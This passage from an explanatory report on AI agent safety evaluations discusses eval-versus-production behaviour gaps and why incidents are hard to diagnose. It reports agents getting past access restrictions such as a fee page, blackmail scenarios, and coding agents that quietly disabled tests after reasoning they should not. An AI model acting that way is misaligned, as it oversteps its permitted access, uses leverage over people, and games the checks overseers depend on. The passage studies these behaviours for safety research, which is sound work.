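Staged tests can also give the wrong rate of bad behavior, sometimes by overstating it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. If the same is true of the blackmail scenarios, their results overstate how often agents would behave that way in real use.

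The cause of an incident is equally uncertain. An agent that bypasses a restriction may have learned in training that finishing the task is what matters. It may tend to act before checking, a habit Plaut found in open-weight models, or its safety training may never have covered the situation. In the security tests, people had also given the models a false description of their setting. Breaking into a system can be the assigned task in a simulation but is an intrusion on the open internet, so part of the fault lay in the specification. An incident report describes one combination of model, instruction and setting, and researchers would need to change these one at a time to find the cause.

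It is also often unclear whether an agent misread its instructions or understood and disregarded them. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect figures from a website, and the agent bypasses a page that requires a fee. It may have believed that the request covered this, or it may have recognised the fee as a limit and ignored it. The record of its actions would be the same either way. Anthropic also gives less detail about each October case than it normally would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, so it is harder for outsiders to judge what the instructions allowed.

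There is some evidence for each reading. Zhang found coding agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that misreading matters in other cases. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect on its behaviour, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect statements of the purpose shifting the rate in opposite directions.

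A developer could use the same approach after a real incident, rebuilding the situation in a sealed copy of the website and running the agent many times, with and without a sentence saying that the restriction applies to the agent. If the sentence stopped the behaviour, the original instruction was probably unclear to the agent. If the agent continued anyway, a clearer instruction would not be enough to fix the problem.
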